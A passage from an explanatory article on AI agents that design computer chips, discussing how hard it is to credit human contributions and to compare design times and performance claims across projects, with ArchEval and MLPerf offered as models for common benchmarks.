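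It is also unclear what should count as help. Verkor's agent draws on a knowledge base of chip design, and Architect Labs has its own formal verification engine and specification language. The more expertise a company builds into its tools, the shorter its instructions for a new chip can be. An engineer who spends a month improving the agent's knowledge of multipliers contributes to every later chip with a multiplier, but doesn't appear in the account of any of them. Counting a project's architects or the words in its instructions therefore leaves out the human work that all of a company's projects share.

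The times are also hard to compare, because twelve hours for VerCore, two weeks for Redwood and nine months for Jalapeño cover different amounts of work on very different chips. The performance figures have different baselines too, such as an unnamed small core for Frostbite and the best published prefetchers for Agentic Architect. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do the work of computer architects, notes that there is no universal way to compare results from different simulators.

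Janapa Reddi suggests learning from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for machine-learning systems. MLPerf made results comparable by fixing the tasks, measures and rules, and it let competitors challenge one another's submissions. A company's record of its own design process has neither safeguard, but it gives outsiders something specific to question.

ArchEval partly provides a common test by giving agents the same design problems. At one level of difficulty, an agent gets a simulator's source code and has to set up its own experiments, so the human contribution is the same for every agent. But the benchmark covers architecture in simulation, so a good score isn't evidence that an agent can take a design through to a layout.
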